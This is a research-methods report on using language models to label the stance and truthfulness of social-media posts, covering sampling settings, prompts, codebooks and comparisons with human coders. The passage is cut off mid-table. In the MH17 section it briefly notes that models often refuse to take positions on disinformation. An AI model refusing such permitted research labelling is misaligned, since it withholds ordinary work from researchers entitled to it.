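- **Claude Fable 5.1**, released in September 2026, accepts only a temperature of 1.0 or no setting at all, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*.
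- **Claude Sonnet 5** no longer supports temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that requests through its service still succeed, but that the setting has no effect.
- **Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** also ignore it, as Schmalbach reports in *Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite Ignore Temperature...* Future models will return an error instead, according to guidance from Google that EvoLink quotes.
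- **OpenAI's reasoning models** generally do not accept it. A user's table in *Request for Compatibility Matrix*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, lists GPT-5.2 as an exception when its reasoning effort is set to "none".
- **Open-weight models**, such as Llama 3.3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, still allow any temperature when researchers run them on their own machines.

An ignored temperature setting is worse for a researcher than an error message, because a paper may then report a temperature of zero for labels sampled at another temperature. Setting a seed, the number that fixes a program's random draws, does not guarantee repeatable labels either. Google Cloud, for example, promises only a "best effort" to return the same response.

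Researchers can instead repeat the run and report how much the results vary. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) did this with GPT-5, which does not let users set the temperature. In three runs of a software-testing task, the success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements. Individual results can therefore change even when the average is stable.

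### Repeatable labels can be wrong

In *The Shifting Landscape of Vaccine Discourse*, Gyawali, Caragea and colleagues (2025) tested several temperatures on a stance task. They labelled 500 posts by hand as in favour of vaccines, against them or neither, and had Llama 3.3 label the same posts five times.

| Temperature | Accuracy against the human labels |
|---|---|
| 0 | 66.32% ± 2.01 |
| 0.4 | 66.32% ± 1.94 |
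| 0.7 | 66.36% ± 2.14 |
| 1.0 | 66.40% ± 2.19 |

The lowest and highest accuracies differ by less than half a post out of 500. Gyawali and colleagues saw no reason to prefer a temperature of zero and used 0.4 for their main analysis.

The ± figures are harder to interpret. The paper describes the one for 0.4 as a standard deviation over the five runs, but runs should vary much less at zero than at 1.0, and these figures are almost the same. They are also close to the 2.1 points of sampling error expected from a test on 500 posts, so they are weak evidence about how often labels changed between runs.

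The model's errors had a clear pattern. In the runs at temperature 0.4, it correctly identified 93% of the posts against vaccines and 88% of those in favour, but only 23% of the 167 neutral ones. It labelled about 240 posts "against", compared with 141 in the human labels. For example, an angry post complained that the eligible age for a vaccine kept going up. The human label was "in favour", but the model chose "against". Running the model at temperature zero would make such a mistake more repeatable but would not correct it.

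Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, measured repeatability and accuracy separately. They asked models each question in a multiple-choice knowledge test ten times, and counted an answer as consistent if it came up at least nine times. At a temperature of 0.3, Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98% of the questions, but it was consistently wrong on 18% of all questions. Even at 1.0 it was consistent on 94%, and its accuracy stayed at 80.5%. This may explain why temperature made so little difference to the vaccine labels, which came from the same model.

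Smaller models were more sensitive to temperature. As it rose from 0.3 to 1.0, the share of questions that Llama 3 8B answered consistently fell from 53% to 11%, and its accuracy fell from 59% to 43%. A low temperature therefore matters more with a small model, and the vaccine result does not show that the choice of temperature is harmless in general.

Labels that stay the same across repeated runs may still change when the researcher rewords the prompt. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* reports that small changes to the input at temperature zero raised the share of distinct outputs from 24% to 57% for GPT-4o mini and from 9% to 27% for Llama 3.1 8B. Baltes and colleagues cite an extreme case in which prompt formatting alone shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Information about a post's author can also affect labels, as in the party-cue experiment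 described later in this report, which also ran at temperature zero.

The order in which the prompt lists the permitted labels may also affect which one the model chooses. Pinhanez and colleagues cite earlier research on how models respond when the answers to multiple-choice questions are reordered. To check for this effect, researchers need only rerun a few hundred posts with the labels in reverse order. If many posts receive a different label, the original results partly reflect the arbitrary order of the list.

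### Choosing the model and the prompt

Researchers also have to choose a model, decide whether to include labelled examples, and word the instructions. McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026), in *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, tested how these choices combine. They ran six open-weight models on four tasks:

- how far speakers at meetings of EU finance ministers approved of a proposal
- whether sentences in European Parliament speeches present environmental impacts as near or distant
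- whether news articles describe the US economy positively or negatively
- which policy topic a speech in New Zealand's parliament is about

Each task had a different best model. GPT OSS, the smallest of the six at 20 billion parameters, roughly tied with Qwen 3 for the best average, ahead of models more than three times its size. Among the versions of DeepSeek R1, the one with 8 billion parameters did best and the larger ones did worse, possibly because its developers built the different sizes from different base models.

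Adding examples raised DeepSeek R1's average F1 by about 0.05 but lowered the scores of GPT OSS and Qwen 3, the two strongest models without examples. McLaren and colleagues also tried two popular ways of changing the prompt. One was a persona, which tells the model that it is an expert political scientist, and the other was an instruction to think step by step. Some of the largest effects on F1 were:

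| Change to the prompt | Model and task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding examples | DeepSeek R1, environmental impacts | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Adding a persona | Llama 3.1, environmental impacts | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Llama 3.1, environmental impacts | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | DeepSeek R1, economic news | 0.71 | 0.47 |

The same instruction helped one model and hurt another, and two common pieces of advice had opposite effects on Llama 3.1 in the same task. A prompt that worked well in someone else's study may therefore not work as well in a new one, and needs to be tested first.

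None of the four tasks uses social-media posts. The models also ran at their default temperatures, which ranged from 0.6 to 1.0, so some of the smaller differences may be random. Randomness is unlikely to explain a fall as large as the one from 0.57 to 0.23.

McLaren and colleagues recommend comparing models first, with a plain prompt and no examples, because the choice of model mattered most. They recommend trying examples next, and changing the prompt style only if the results are still poor. Each round of changes risks fitting the prompt to the quirks of the test posts, so anyone who revises a prompt repeatedly should keep a separate set of human-labelled posts for one final test. Choosing among configurations after seeing the results can also lead to wrong conclusions in the later analysis.

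### When the model has its own idea of the label

A codebook may define a word differently from how the model learned it in training. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026) gives the example of "you are awful at this", which might count as toxic under the rules of an online game but not under a hate-speech codebook that requires an attack on a protected group.

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied such conflicts with nine models and five main collections of online messages, each with its own definition of toxic, hateful or offensive content. They ran all the labelling at temperature zero. They asked each model to explain the concept in its own words, then measured how similar the explanation was to the official definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a collection's definition tended to label that collection more accurately.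 The correlation was moderate (0.41 after accounting for differences between collections) and does not show that the model's prior idea caused the errors.

They also tested whether better instructions corrected the models' mistakes. The models first labelled messages with only the name of the concept, and then with a definition, examples or both, some of them chosen by automatic prompt-writing software. The added material corrected only 34.8% of the original errors. It corrected fewer of the errors that a model had been confident about, fixing about 52% when the model had rated its confidence at 60 to 70 out of 100 and 21% when the rating was above 90. Average accuracy rose by only about two percentage points with the official definition, partly because new instructions also made some correct labels wrong.

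The models did respond to definitions, however. When Casanova and colleagues replaced the official definitions with ones from other collections, the models marked too few messages under narrow definitions of hate speech and too many under a broad definition of toxicity in games. The models' average confidence stayed between 85 and 91 throughout, so a high confidence rating is no evidence that the researcher has supplied the right definition. One of the replacement definitions gave slightly higher accuracy than the official ones (82.6% against 82.0%).

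That last result suggests a second explanation for the persistent errors. The human labels may not follow the official definitions closely, in which case some of the "errors" are correct readings of the codebook and no prompt should change them. The study cannot fully separate this explanation from the possibility that models apply their own definitions instead of the ones they are given. It also tested mostly older models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o mini, on judgements about toxicity rather than stance or veracity. Newer models may follow definitions better.

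Asking the model to define each label before the main run is still a quick precaution. If it defines "against" as "negative or angry in tone", for example, it may label posts by sentiment instead of stance. The researcher also needs to test the model on human-labelled posts, especially ones where the codebook departs from everyday usage.

### Label first or rationale first

Researchers who want a rationale must decide whether the model writes it before or after the label. The order matters because each token depends only on the text before it.

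If the model writes the label first, the rationale cannot have produced it. Pinhanez and colleagues, for example, asked for the letter of the answer followed by a step-by-step explanation, but in most runs they cut the reply off after three tokens, so they got the answers without the explanations. A rationale written after the label may still correctly name the features of the post that led to the label.

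If the model writes the rationale before the label, the rationale can influence the label. But the model also processes the post and the codebook, and something in the post may lead it to choose the same label regardless of the rationale. Repeating the prompt at temperature zero cannot settle this, because it will usually produce the same rationale and label. Researchers have to change part of the text and see whether the label changes.

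A reasoning model writes its trace before the label, even if the prompt asks for the label first. The trace may therefore have influenced the label, but the short rationale after the label did not. A study that reports only "the model's explanation" does not make clear which text it examined.

Whether the model writes its rationale before or after the label can also affect the label, as the mixed results of step-by-step prompting show. Putting the rationale first can make labels less repeatable too, because it adds dozens of tokens at which two runs may diverge. Researchers should therefore measure agreement with human coders using the same order as in the main run, because accuracy measured with a labels-only prompt may not hold when the prompt asks for reasons first.

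### What to record

Incomplete records can make a study impossible to repeat. Baltes and colleagues describe a check of 85 software-engineering papers about LLMs. Eighteen used OpenAI models and shared their materials, but only five of those had shared enough to run, and none of the five fully reproduced the original results. Even default settings can be lost. In a Google forum post titled *Need default temperature/top_p/top_k values for gemini-pro-vision model*, a researcher trying to repeat earlier experiments asks for the default temperature of a model that is no longer available.

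Drawing on the recommendations of McLaren and colleagues and Baltes and colleagues, a researcher should record at least:

- the model's exact name, version and size, who hosted it, and the dates of the run
- the full prompt, including the codebook, any examples, the order of the labels and the position of the rationale
- the temperature and other sampling settings, including defaults, and whether the model actually accepted them
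- the reasoning effort, if the model has such a setting
- for a model run locally, the software, hardware, batch size and quantisation, which is the reduced precision used to store the model's numbers
- every raw reply, and the token probabilities if the service provides them

Baltes and colleagues also recommend running an open model alongside a commercial one, since other researchers can keep a copy of the open model. Even if nobody can run the original model again, others can check how the researcher turned its saved replies into labels. To show how stable the labels are, the researcher can have the model label a sample of posts several times and report how many received different labels across runs.

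## How closely models match human coders on stance

When human coders agree on a post's stance, the best models give the same label more than 80% of the time. They do worse on posts the coders disagree on. Scores also depend heavily on the prompt and the codebook. OpenAI's o3, for instance, had the best result of 21 models in one of the studies below and the worst of three in another.

### Early claims

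In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported that ChatGPT labelled texts more accurately than crowd workers. According to Haman's summary in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), ChatGPT did better on stance, relevance, topic and framing across four datasets, at about a thirtieth of the cost per item. However, Li and Conrad (2024), in *Advancing Annotation of Stance in Social Media Posts*, cite other researchers' warning that ChatGPT may have seen widely used stance datasets during training, which would inflate its scores on them.

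Törnberg (2024), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, reported that GPT-4 beat experts at identifying a politician's party from a single tweet, choosing between the two largest parties in the politician's country. On the American tweets, GPT-4 was right 93.4% of the time, ahead of both the experts and the crowd workers. This figure measures accuracy rather than agreement with a coder, because a politician's party is a matter of record.

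Törnberg's task, identifying the party of the politician who wrote a tweet, differs from stance detection. A tweet that wishes a staff member a happy birthday takes no position, but it still has a correct party label. A high score shows that GPT-4 knows how each party's politicians tend to write. A stance coder has to set that knowledge aside whenever a politician departs from the party line.

### Clear posts and divided coders

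Li and Conrad tested stance directly, using tweets about a proposal to ask about citizenship in the 2020 US census. They split 1,000 tweets into ten sets and had ten crowd workers rate each set. The workers rated each tweet on a slider from −50 (its author opposes the question) to 50 (its author favours it). Li and Conrad labelled a tweet "favour" if its average rating was above 17, "oppose" if it was below −17, and "neutral" if it was in between. The workers rated the tweets in May and June 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, so they almost certainly didn't get their answers from a chatbot.

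Li and Conrad then compared eight models on 200 of the tweets. With two labelled examples in the prompt, Llama 3 70B reached an F1 of 0.90 for "favour" and 0.72 for "oppose", and GPT-4 reached 0.86 and 0.61. Without the examples, both models scored about 0.82 and 0.58. Weaker models did far worse, and Llama 2 13B found almost none of the "favour" tweets (0.03).

The two leading models matched the human label less often when the workers' ratings were more spread out. For each ten-point rise in the standard deviation, the odds of a match fell by about 35%. Li and Conrad treat a wide spread as a sign that the tweet only implies its stance. That is plausible and fits the earlier finding that models and people struggle with the same political-science texts. However, averaging could produce part of the effect. If five workers rate a tweet at 40 and five at −40, the average is zero and the label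 is "neutral", although no worker thought the author was neutral.

Some researchers remove disputed posts before they score the models. Togay, Kunneman and colleagues (2026) collected 1,084 posts from r/NeutralPolitics, a strictly moderated Reddit forum, for *Large Language Models Unpack Complex Political Opinions through Target-Stance Extraction*. Coders chose each post's target from a list of 138, which included Joe Biden and the minimum wage, and then labelled the stance towards it. Three research assistants trained for three weeks, and two of them labelled each post. They chose the same target for 568 posts and also agreed on the stance for 385 of those. Alpha for stance on the 568 posts, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.49.

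Togay and colleagues ran their main test of the models on 200 expert-validated posts on which the two coders had agreed, which made the set easier than the one the coders had labelled. They ran the models at temperature zero, except for o3, which does not support it. Without examples, the leading models had a stance F1 between 0.80 and 0.84. The best result was 0.87, from o3 with examples and a short description of each target. This is the highest of dozens of combinations tried on the same 200 posts, so it is probably a little too high.

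The main test by Togay and colleagues includes only posts on which the annotators agreed with each other, so the annotators' own score would be close to 100%. The test therefore cannot support the team's conclusion that the best models perform comparably to highly trained annotators. In a smaller but more informative test, the team asked an expert to label 20 posts on which the annotators had disagreed. o3 matched the expert on 12, gave a reasonable alternative on three, and was wrong on five. With so few posts, the true match rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%.

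The team used GPT-4o-mini to find political posts with a rough balance of stances, because random sampling had produced mostly small talk. The coders did not see the model's labels, so their own labels were independent. But because a model helped choose the posts, the sample may contain too few whose stance a model would miss.

Researchers can compare a model with individual people by holding out one person at a time, as in the alternative annotator test. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026) did this in *Beyond Polarization* with 40 spoken statements, rather than posts, from transcripts of online group discussions about proposals such as a wealth tax. Four graduate students independently labelled each statement as opposed, neutral or supportive. The students' alpha was 0.558, and all four agreed on only 15 statements.

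For every statement, Goyal and colleagues held out each student in turn and checked whether that student or GPT-4o came closer to the average of the other three. This gave 160 comparisons:

- 114 were ties
- GPT-4o was closer in 36
- the student was closer in 10

Goyal and colleagues report that GPT-4o matched or exceeded the held-out student in 94% of comparisons. The student matched or exceeded GPT-4o in 78%, and the two figures overlap because ties count for both. GPT-4o still comes out ahead, but the method favors cautious ratings, because "neutral" is always fairly close to the other three students' average when they disagree. This is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o did no worse than a typical rater, but it covers only 40 statements.

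### Replies on Truth Social

In a conversation, the target of a stance is often whatever the previous person said. *TruthStance* (Ameen, Brown and colleagues, 2025) labelled comments on Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, as for, against or neutral towards the claim each one answers. Two coders independently labelled a first batch and agreed with a kappa of 0.76. They discussed their disagreements, then labelled about 750 more comments before the team chose a model.

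The team tried three models with three kinds of prompt: a request for step-by-step reasoning, a set of labelled examples, and a combination of the two. They used the majority label from three runs. The table shows macro-F1.

| Model | Reasoning | Examples | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| o3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.32 |

As a baseline, Ameen and colleagues trained a support vector machine, a much older and simpler kind of classifier, on the human labels. It had a macro-F1 of 0.67 and an accuracy of 77%. Neither DeepSeek-V3 nor o3 exceeded 72% accuracy with any prompt. Gemini reached 84% with its best prompt, and the team used that model and prompt to label another 107,873 comments. They chose the pair using the same 750 comments on which they measured its accuracy, so its accuracy on the rest is likely to be slightly lower.

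When the prompt contained examples, o3's accuracy was about 42%, below the 60% it would have scored by labelling every comment "for". Given its results on Reddit, this is hard to explain as a failure to understand stance. A fault in the prompt or in the extraction of labels seems more likely, but Ameen and colleagues do not identify a cause. Anyone who had tested only the prompt with examples would have concluded that o3 cannot do this task.

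### Prompted models and trained classifiers

Researchers with some labelled posts can put a few in the prompt or use them all to train a classifier. Studies differ on which works better.

Sun, Pendyala and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Social Media Annotation of HPV Vaccine Skepticism and Misinformation*, found that prompting generally outperformed fine-tuning at labelling tweets as in favour of the HPV vaccine, neutral or opposed. They varied the instructions, the number of examples and how they chose the examples. GPT-4 Turbo did best, with detailed instructions and six examples drawn from all three classes. Adding more examples did not reliably help, and it lowered GPT-4 Turbo's performance.

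Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025), researchers at the RAND Corporation, reached the opposite conclusion in *Stay Tuned*. They studied tweets about Joe Biden and Donald Trump from around the 2020 election, and gave each tweet a continuous stance score instead of a category. Models trained on hand-scored tweets about the same candidate were more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o with any prompt they tried. The difference mattered most for tweets that mention both men, where a model must identify the target of the praise or criticism. Even at temperature zero, scores varied slightly between runs, usually within 0.1 points.

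A second set of 20,442 tweets, all by members of Congress, were labelled by the author's party. A Democrat's tweet counted as favourable if it mentioned Biden and unfavourable if it mentioned Trump. This makes a very large test practical because nobody has to read the tweets to label them, but the label may not match the stance a tweet expresses. A model could also get a perfect score by recognising the author and noting which politician the tweet mentions, without judging its stance. Models do respond to party cues, as a later section describes.

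Lee and colleagues also found that a model trained for the task did better. They trained RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, on some of their 900 labelled Reddit comments about false claims and tested it on the others. Its macro-F1 was 0.62, compared with 0.50 for Claude Haiku 4.5, the best model without task-specific training or examples. The gap was widest for comments that spread a claim, where RoBERTa's F1 was 0.52 and Haiku's was 0.34.

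The prompted models, however, were given much less information. Their prompt contained only the comment and three general labels, such as "spreads misinformation", and did not name the claim. The human annotators had a description of each label for each topic. For the claim that Trump told Americans to drink bleach, ridicule and political humour counted as spreading it, presumably because such jokes presuppose that the claim is true. Without the claim in its prompt, a model has no basis for labelling a joke about bleach that way, whereas RoBERTa could learn the pattern from labelled comments.

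More specific labels narrowed the gap. When the prompt listed labels written for each topic, the average macro-F1 of Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 0.42 to 0.57. Lee and colleagues wrote these labels after inspecting the annotated comments, so 0.57 may be too high. They did not test prompts with examples, which had helped the leading models on the census tweets.

The human labels in this study were not fully independent of language models, because GPT-4o suggested comments for each category and a person confirmed or rejected them. If anything, this procedure should favour comments that language models classify easily, so it does not explain why they performed worse than RoBERTa. The two annotators had a kappa of 0.75.

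The safest course for a new project is to compare a prompted model with a trained classifier on labelled posts that neither has seen. In two of these studies, a few hundred labels were enough to train a competitive classifier, and a researcher needs about as many to validate a prompted model anyway.

### Recurring errors

#### Implicit stance

Models sometimes infer less from a post than human coders do. Li and Conrad also asked whether each tweet's author knew that the Supreme Court had barred the citizenship question. People rarely say what they don't know, so coders had to infer it, for example from a tweet that celebrated the plan as if it were going ahead. The best F1 for "not aware" was 0.37. Llama 2 13B sometimes replied "can't tell" because the tweet contained no explicit statement, although the human coders had reached a judgment.

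Stronger models can infer too much. One Reddit user asked why the Democratic Party does not treat campaign finance reform as a major issue. The coders labelled the post neutral towards the party, but o3 treated the question as criticism and labelled it negative. Togay and colleagues saw the same tendency in the posts on which their coders had disagreed. Neither reading is absurd, and a rule for pointed questions, like the one in the Weibo codebook, would help both people and models.

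#### Irony

Haman tested sarcasm with ContentBench, a set of 1,000 synthetic posts about academic research. One post effusively praises a mindfulness exercise that raised students' scores by 0.8 points on a 100-point test. Only 11 of 59 models labelled it as sarcasm, and the rest as genuine praise. In the half of the dataset with equal numbers of each category, the models correctly labelled 52% of the sarcastic posts on average, compared with at least 93% of the posts in every other category.

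Models vary widely in how well they detect sarcasm. Half of the test set consists of 500 sarcastic posts that GPT-3.5 Turbo had mislabelled. At temperature zero, several inexpensive models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified all 500, while Llama 3.2 3B identified 4%. Sarcasm of this kind is therefore mainly a problem for older and smaller models.

ContentBench does not measure agreement with human coders. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts, and Haman kept only those to which both models and Claude Opus 4.1 gave the same label. Haman then reviewed the labels, but no independent coders took part. This procedure removes any post whose sarcasm is doubtful, and such posts are common on real social media. In the study of Reddit comments, the two human annotators rarely confused spreading a claim with correcting it, but when they did, the comment was usually sarcastic or ironic.

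Cleaning the data can make irony harder to spot. Griswold and colleagues removed emojis, images and links from the tweets they studied, but a rolling-eyes emoji may be the only sign that a compliment is insincere.

#### Missing thread context

Suppose someone writes that the congestion charge should return, a second person replies that it never worked, and a third answers the second with "Totally agree". The third comment opposes the charge, but it looks like support when read alone or with only the original post.

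Ameen and colleagues deal with this by labelling each comment's stance towards the one directly above it. They can then follow the chain upwards, so that agreeing with an opponent counts as opposing the original post. A neutral comment breaks the chain, so they exclude everything below it. Errors also build up along the chain, so if each label is right 84% of the time and the errors are independent, all three labels in a chain are right only about 59% of the time.

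Giving a model more of the thread does not always help. When Togay and colleagues added up to four surrounding posts to the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B's stance F1 rose from 0.78 to 0.84, GPT-4.1's fell from 0.81 to 0.78, and o3's stayed at 0.84. A fair test would give coders and models the same context, but these coders had seen only the discussion title and the post itself. A model that used the extra posts to interpret a stance more accurately could therefore be marked wrong.

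#### The neutral class

When o3 had identified the right target on Reddit, it correctly labelled 93% of the positive posts and 88% of the negative ones, but only 69% of the neutral ones. Llama 3.3 had much more trouble with neutral posts among the vaccine posts described earlier. Human coders also find neutral posts difficult. When the Reddit coders agreed on a target but not on the stance, one of them had chosen "neutral" in 149 of 183 cases.

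Part of the trouble is that "neutral" covers several things. The author may have mixed feelings or no opinion, the post may be off topic, or the coder may be unable to tell. On Truth Social the label includes vague, irrelevant and promotional replies. In the census study it also includes tweets on which the raters' opposing judgments cancelled out. Separate labels for "mixed" and "no stance" would at least show which of these a model gets wrong.

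As in the congestion-charge table earlier, such mistakes can tilt a count of opinions even when the overall score is respectable.

### Why the scores differ

The table sets the studies side by side. Its scores do not rank the models, because almost everything else varies as well.

| Study | Texts | Reference labels | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Conrad | 200 tweets on a census question | Average of ten crowd workers | F1 of 0.90 for "favour" and 0.72 for "oppose" |
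| Togay and colleagues | 200 Reddit posts on US politics | Two coders in agreement, checked by an expert | F1 of 0.87 |
| Ameen and colleagues | About 750 Truth Social comments | Trained coders, kappa 0.76 on a first batch | Macro-F1 of 0.78 |
| Goyal and colleagues | 40 spoken statements | Average of three raters, alpha 0.558 among all four | Model closer in 36 comparisons, person in 10, 114 ties |
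| Griswold and colleagues | Tweets on Biden and Trump | Hand-assigned scores, or the author's party | Training on the same target beat prompting |
| Sun and colleagues | Tweets on the HPV vaccine | Three stance classes | Six examples and detailed instructions worked best |
| Lee and colleagues | 900 Reddit comments on false claims | GPT-4o suggestions that a person confirmed, kappa 0.75 | Macro-F1 of 0.62 with training, 0.50 with general labels in a prompt |
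| Haman | 1,000 synthetic posts on research | Three models in agreement | Up to 99.8% agreement |

Differences in how the reference labels were chosen probably account for much of the variation in scores. The near-perfect scores on ContentBench come from posts on which three strong models already agreed, and the 0.87 on Reddit comes from posts on which two people agreed. Ameen and colleagues kept the disputed comments, so the model that scored 0.78 in their study may be an equally good annotator that was given harder comments.

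The tasks also differ in difficulty, since judging whether someone favours a census question is simpler than judging whether a reply endorses a claim the prompt never mentions. On Reddit the model also had to find the target, and o3's F1 for that was only 0.76. A researcher who needs both the target and the stance will therefore get fewer usable labels than the stance score suggests.

The studies also use different metrics. Marking every Truth Social comment as "for" would give an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 0.25. Li and Conrad report F1 for "favour" and "oppose" but not for "neutral", which is a difficult class in other studies.

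Temperature is unlikely to explain much. Togay, Griswold and Haman set it to zero where they could, and Lee and colleagues did so for the Llama models. Li and Conrad, Ameen and Goyal do not state it. The age of the models matters more. Several of the lowest scores came from 2023 models, and the newest model in these studies is Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Lee and colleagues ran in April 2026. Current models may well do better on irony and implied opinions.

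## How closely models match human judgments of veracity

Agreement on veracity is harder to interpret than agreement on stance, because human verdicts come from very different procedures and a model can match them without establishing whether a claim is true. In a direct comparison on X, two chatbots agreed with fact-checkers somewhat less often than the fact-checkers agreed with one another. Several studies report higher scores, but these depend heavily on how the researchers chose and labelled the posts.

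### Fact-checkers, crowds and researchers

Fact-checkers look for evidence, so a model that matches them probably has the facts right, although fact-checkers sometimes disagree with one another. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) studied the fact-checks that X users requested from the chatbots Grok and Perplexity in 2025. They compared the chatbots' ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers.

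| Comparison | Same rating |
|---|---|
| Fact-checkers with one another | 64.0% |
| Perplexity's bot with fact-checkers | 57.7% |
| Grok's bot with fact-checkers | 54.5% |

Both bots agreed with the fact-checkers significantly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other. The API versions of Grok did better, and their agreement did not differ significantly from the fact-checkers' own rate. Researchers normally use an API to label posts, so the Grok bot's score may understate the agreement they would get. But with only 100 posts, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the model and the fact-checkers are equally good.

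Fact-checkers can also agree more often than this. *Rumour Evaluation with Very Large Language Models* (Shehata, Cohen and Clarke, 2024) cites 81.1% agreement on veracity for the RumourEval data, compared with 62.2% on stance. The two veracity figures come from different posts and procedures, so neither sets a general limit. Still, if fact-checkers agree on 64% of a set of posts and a model matches one of them on 90%, the model may well have seen that fact-checker's verdicts.

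A crowd's verdict shows what ordinary readers believe, which may be inaccurate. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (Wack, Warren and Alam, 2026) reviews earlier research in which politically balanced groups of as few as twelve people matched professional fact-checkers on news headlines. Many crowd labels come from smaller and less balanced groups. In the election study described below, three workers from a pool of 14 Democrats, three Republicans and 17 others labelled each post.

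Researchers' own labels often record whether a post fits their definition of misinformation. For example, the two cancer specialists who worked with Pessianzadeh and colleagues disagreed about posts like one in which a user asked whether anyone had tried an Epsom salt soak for an inflamed prostate. They could agree on the medical evidence and still disagree about whether asking the question spreads misinformation. A model that matches such labels has learned what the researchers count as misinformation, as well as something about medicine.

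### Community Notes

Researchers also compare chatbots with X's Community Notes. Volunteers write notes on posts, and X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree find it helpful. A displayed note is therefore good evidence that people across the political spectrum accept the correction, but the absence of a note is very weak evidence that a post is accurate.

*Fact-check?* (2026) examined 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok about. Of these, 84.4% had no Community Note, and only 968 had one that was displayed. Volunteers had also written 2,981 notes confirming that a post was accurate, but X never displays such notes. A researcher who treated every post without a visible note as true would mislabel thousands of posts that nobody had assessed. *Asking Grok* (2026) similarly found Community Notes activity on only about 11% of 69,157 posts put to Grok.

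Grok's replies and the notes also differ in timing. Grok typically replied within a minute, while the median displayed note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok, so note writers may have had evidence that did not exist when Grok answered.

Displayed notes are also more common on falsehoods that are easy to refute. Wack and colleagues studied 2,250 posts about vaccines that volunteers had flagged as misleading. Of the posts that survey participants considered easy to check, 10.5% had a displayed note, compared with 4.6% of those that seemed both plausible and hard to check. A model tested only on posts with displayed notes therefore gets an easier set of false claims than a researcher would find on X.

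Some notes are not human judgments, because X has allowed AI systems to write them since September 2025. By early January 2026, AI systems were writing about 18% of the notes rated helpful, according to Indicator, an online publication. People still rate these notes, but a researcher who wants an independent human reference should exclude them.

### Three ways to reach the right verdict

Suppose traffic counts show that the invented congestion charge did reduce traffic, and a model correctly labels "not one car fewer in the centre" as false. It could have reached that verdict in three ways:

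- It knew about the counts from its training data.
- It found the counts through a web search.
- It judged by the tone, because sweeping statements and exclamation marks are common in false posts.

A model can judge a post's veracity from what it learned in training, from search results or from the post's tone. All three methods give the same agreement with a fact-checker, but they fail on different posts. Knowledge from training fails on recent or obscure claims, and search fails when the evidence is missing or misleading. Judging by tone fails on false posts written calmly and true posts written excitedly.

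Researchers can partly separate the three influences by turning search off, comparing old claims with new ones, or removing clues about the source. Experiments that change only the named source, described later, test the source's influence more directly.

### When the training data contain the answer

Fact-checking organisations publish the claim, the verdict and the evidence together, and other sites often quote these pages. A model trained on them can repeat the verdict without being able to check the claim. Its score will then overestimate its accuracy on claims that nobody has checked yet, which are usually the ones a researcher needs labelled.

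Testing a model on claims that first appeared after its training data end can show how much its accuracy depends on having seen the claims before. Suppose a model without web access is right on 90% of 400 older claims and 60% of 100 newer ones. Its overall accuracy is 84%, but a researcher labelling this month's posts should expect accuracy closer to 60%. The newer claims may also be harder, so a fair comparison needs old and new claims on similar topics. Some claims that look new may also be old rumours that people have recycled.

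Kramer, Golovchenko and Hjorth (2025), in *Detecting pro-kremlin disinformation using large language models*, chose tweets about an event whose facts were already well known, the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine by Russian-controlled forces in 2014. Experts had labelled a tweet as disinformation if it implied that Ukraine, the EU or NATO was responsible, as counter-disinformation if it blamed Russia or the separatists, and otherwise as unrelated. Agreement among the four experts on a shared batch of 500 tweets was 0.77, measured by kappa.

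Kramer and colleagues gave 300 of the tweets, 100 from each category, to several models at temperature zero and to a student research assistant. The table shows the results for disinformation.

| Annotator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| Research assistant | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.61 | 0.54 |

The two larger models did better than the student. Removing usernames and links from the tweets did not change the results, so the models were not simply recognising the accounts or the linked websites.

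But the models were asked whether each tweet was pro-Russian or pro-Ukrainian, partly because models often refuse to take positions on disinformation. They were labelling stance, and the researchers supplied the knowledge that the pro-Russian account of the crash was false. Stance can substitute for veracity only if one side of a dispute is clearly wrong and everyone on that side repeats the falsehood. The study is good evidence that models can recognise implied blame, but provides little evidence about whether they can establish who was responsible.

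Knowledge of the case probably helped too, since many tweets make sense only to someone who knows the competing theories. Kramer and colleagues warn that models may do worse on recent events with less public information. The tweets they studied all concern one event from 2014, so they could not test this.

### A test that a constant answer would win

*Performance of Large Language Models in the Cognitive Analysis of Misinformation* (Wojtczak, McQuire et al., 2026) compared four OpenAI models with a panel of students on posts from MuMiN, a dataset whose labels derive from fact-checkers' verdicts. All models ran at temperature zero. The abstract reports that people outperformed the best model, GPT-4 Turbo.

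The published scores are consistent with a test set of 61 posts, 44 of them misinformation and 17 accurate. Based on those counts, the table includes a hypothetical annotator that labels every post as misinformation, and shows how many of the accurate posts each annotator recognised.

| Annotator | Accuracy | F1 for misinformation | Accurate posts recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "misinformation" | 72.1% | 83.8% | 0 of 17 |
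| Student panel | 70.1% | 81.0% | about 2 of 17 |
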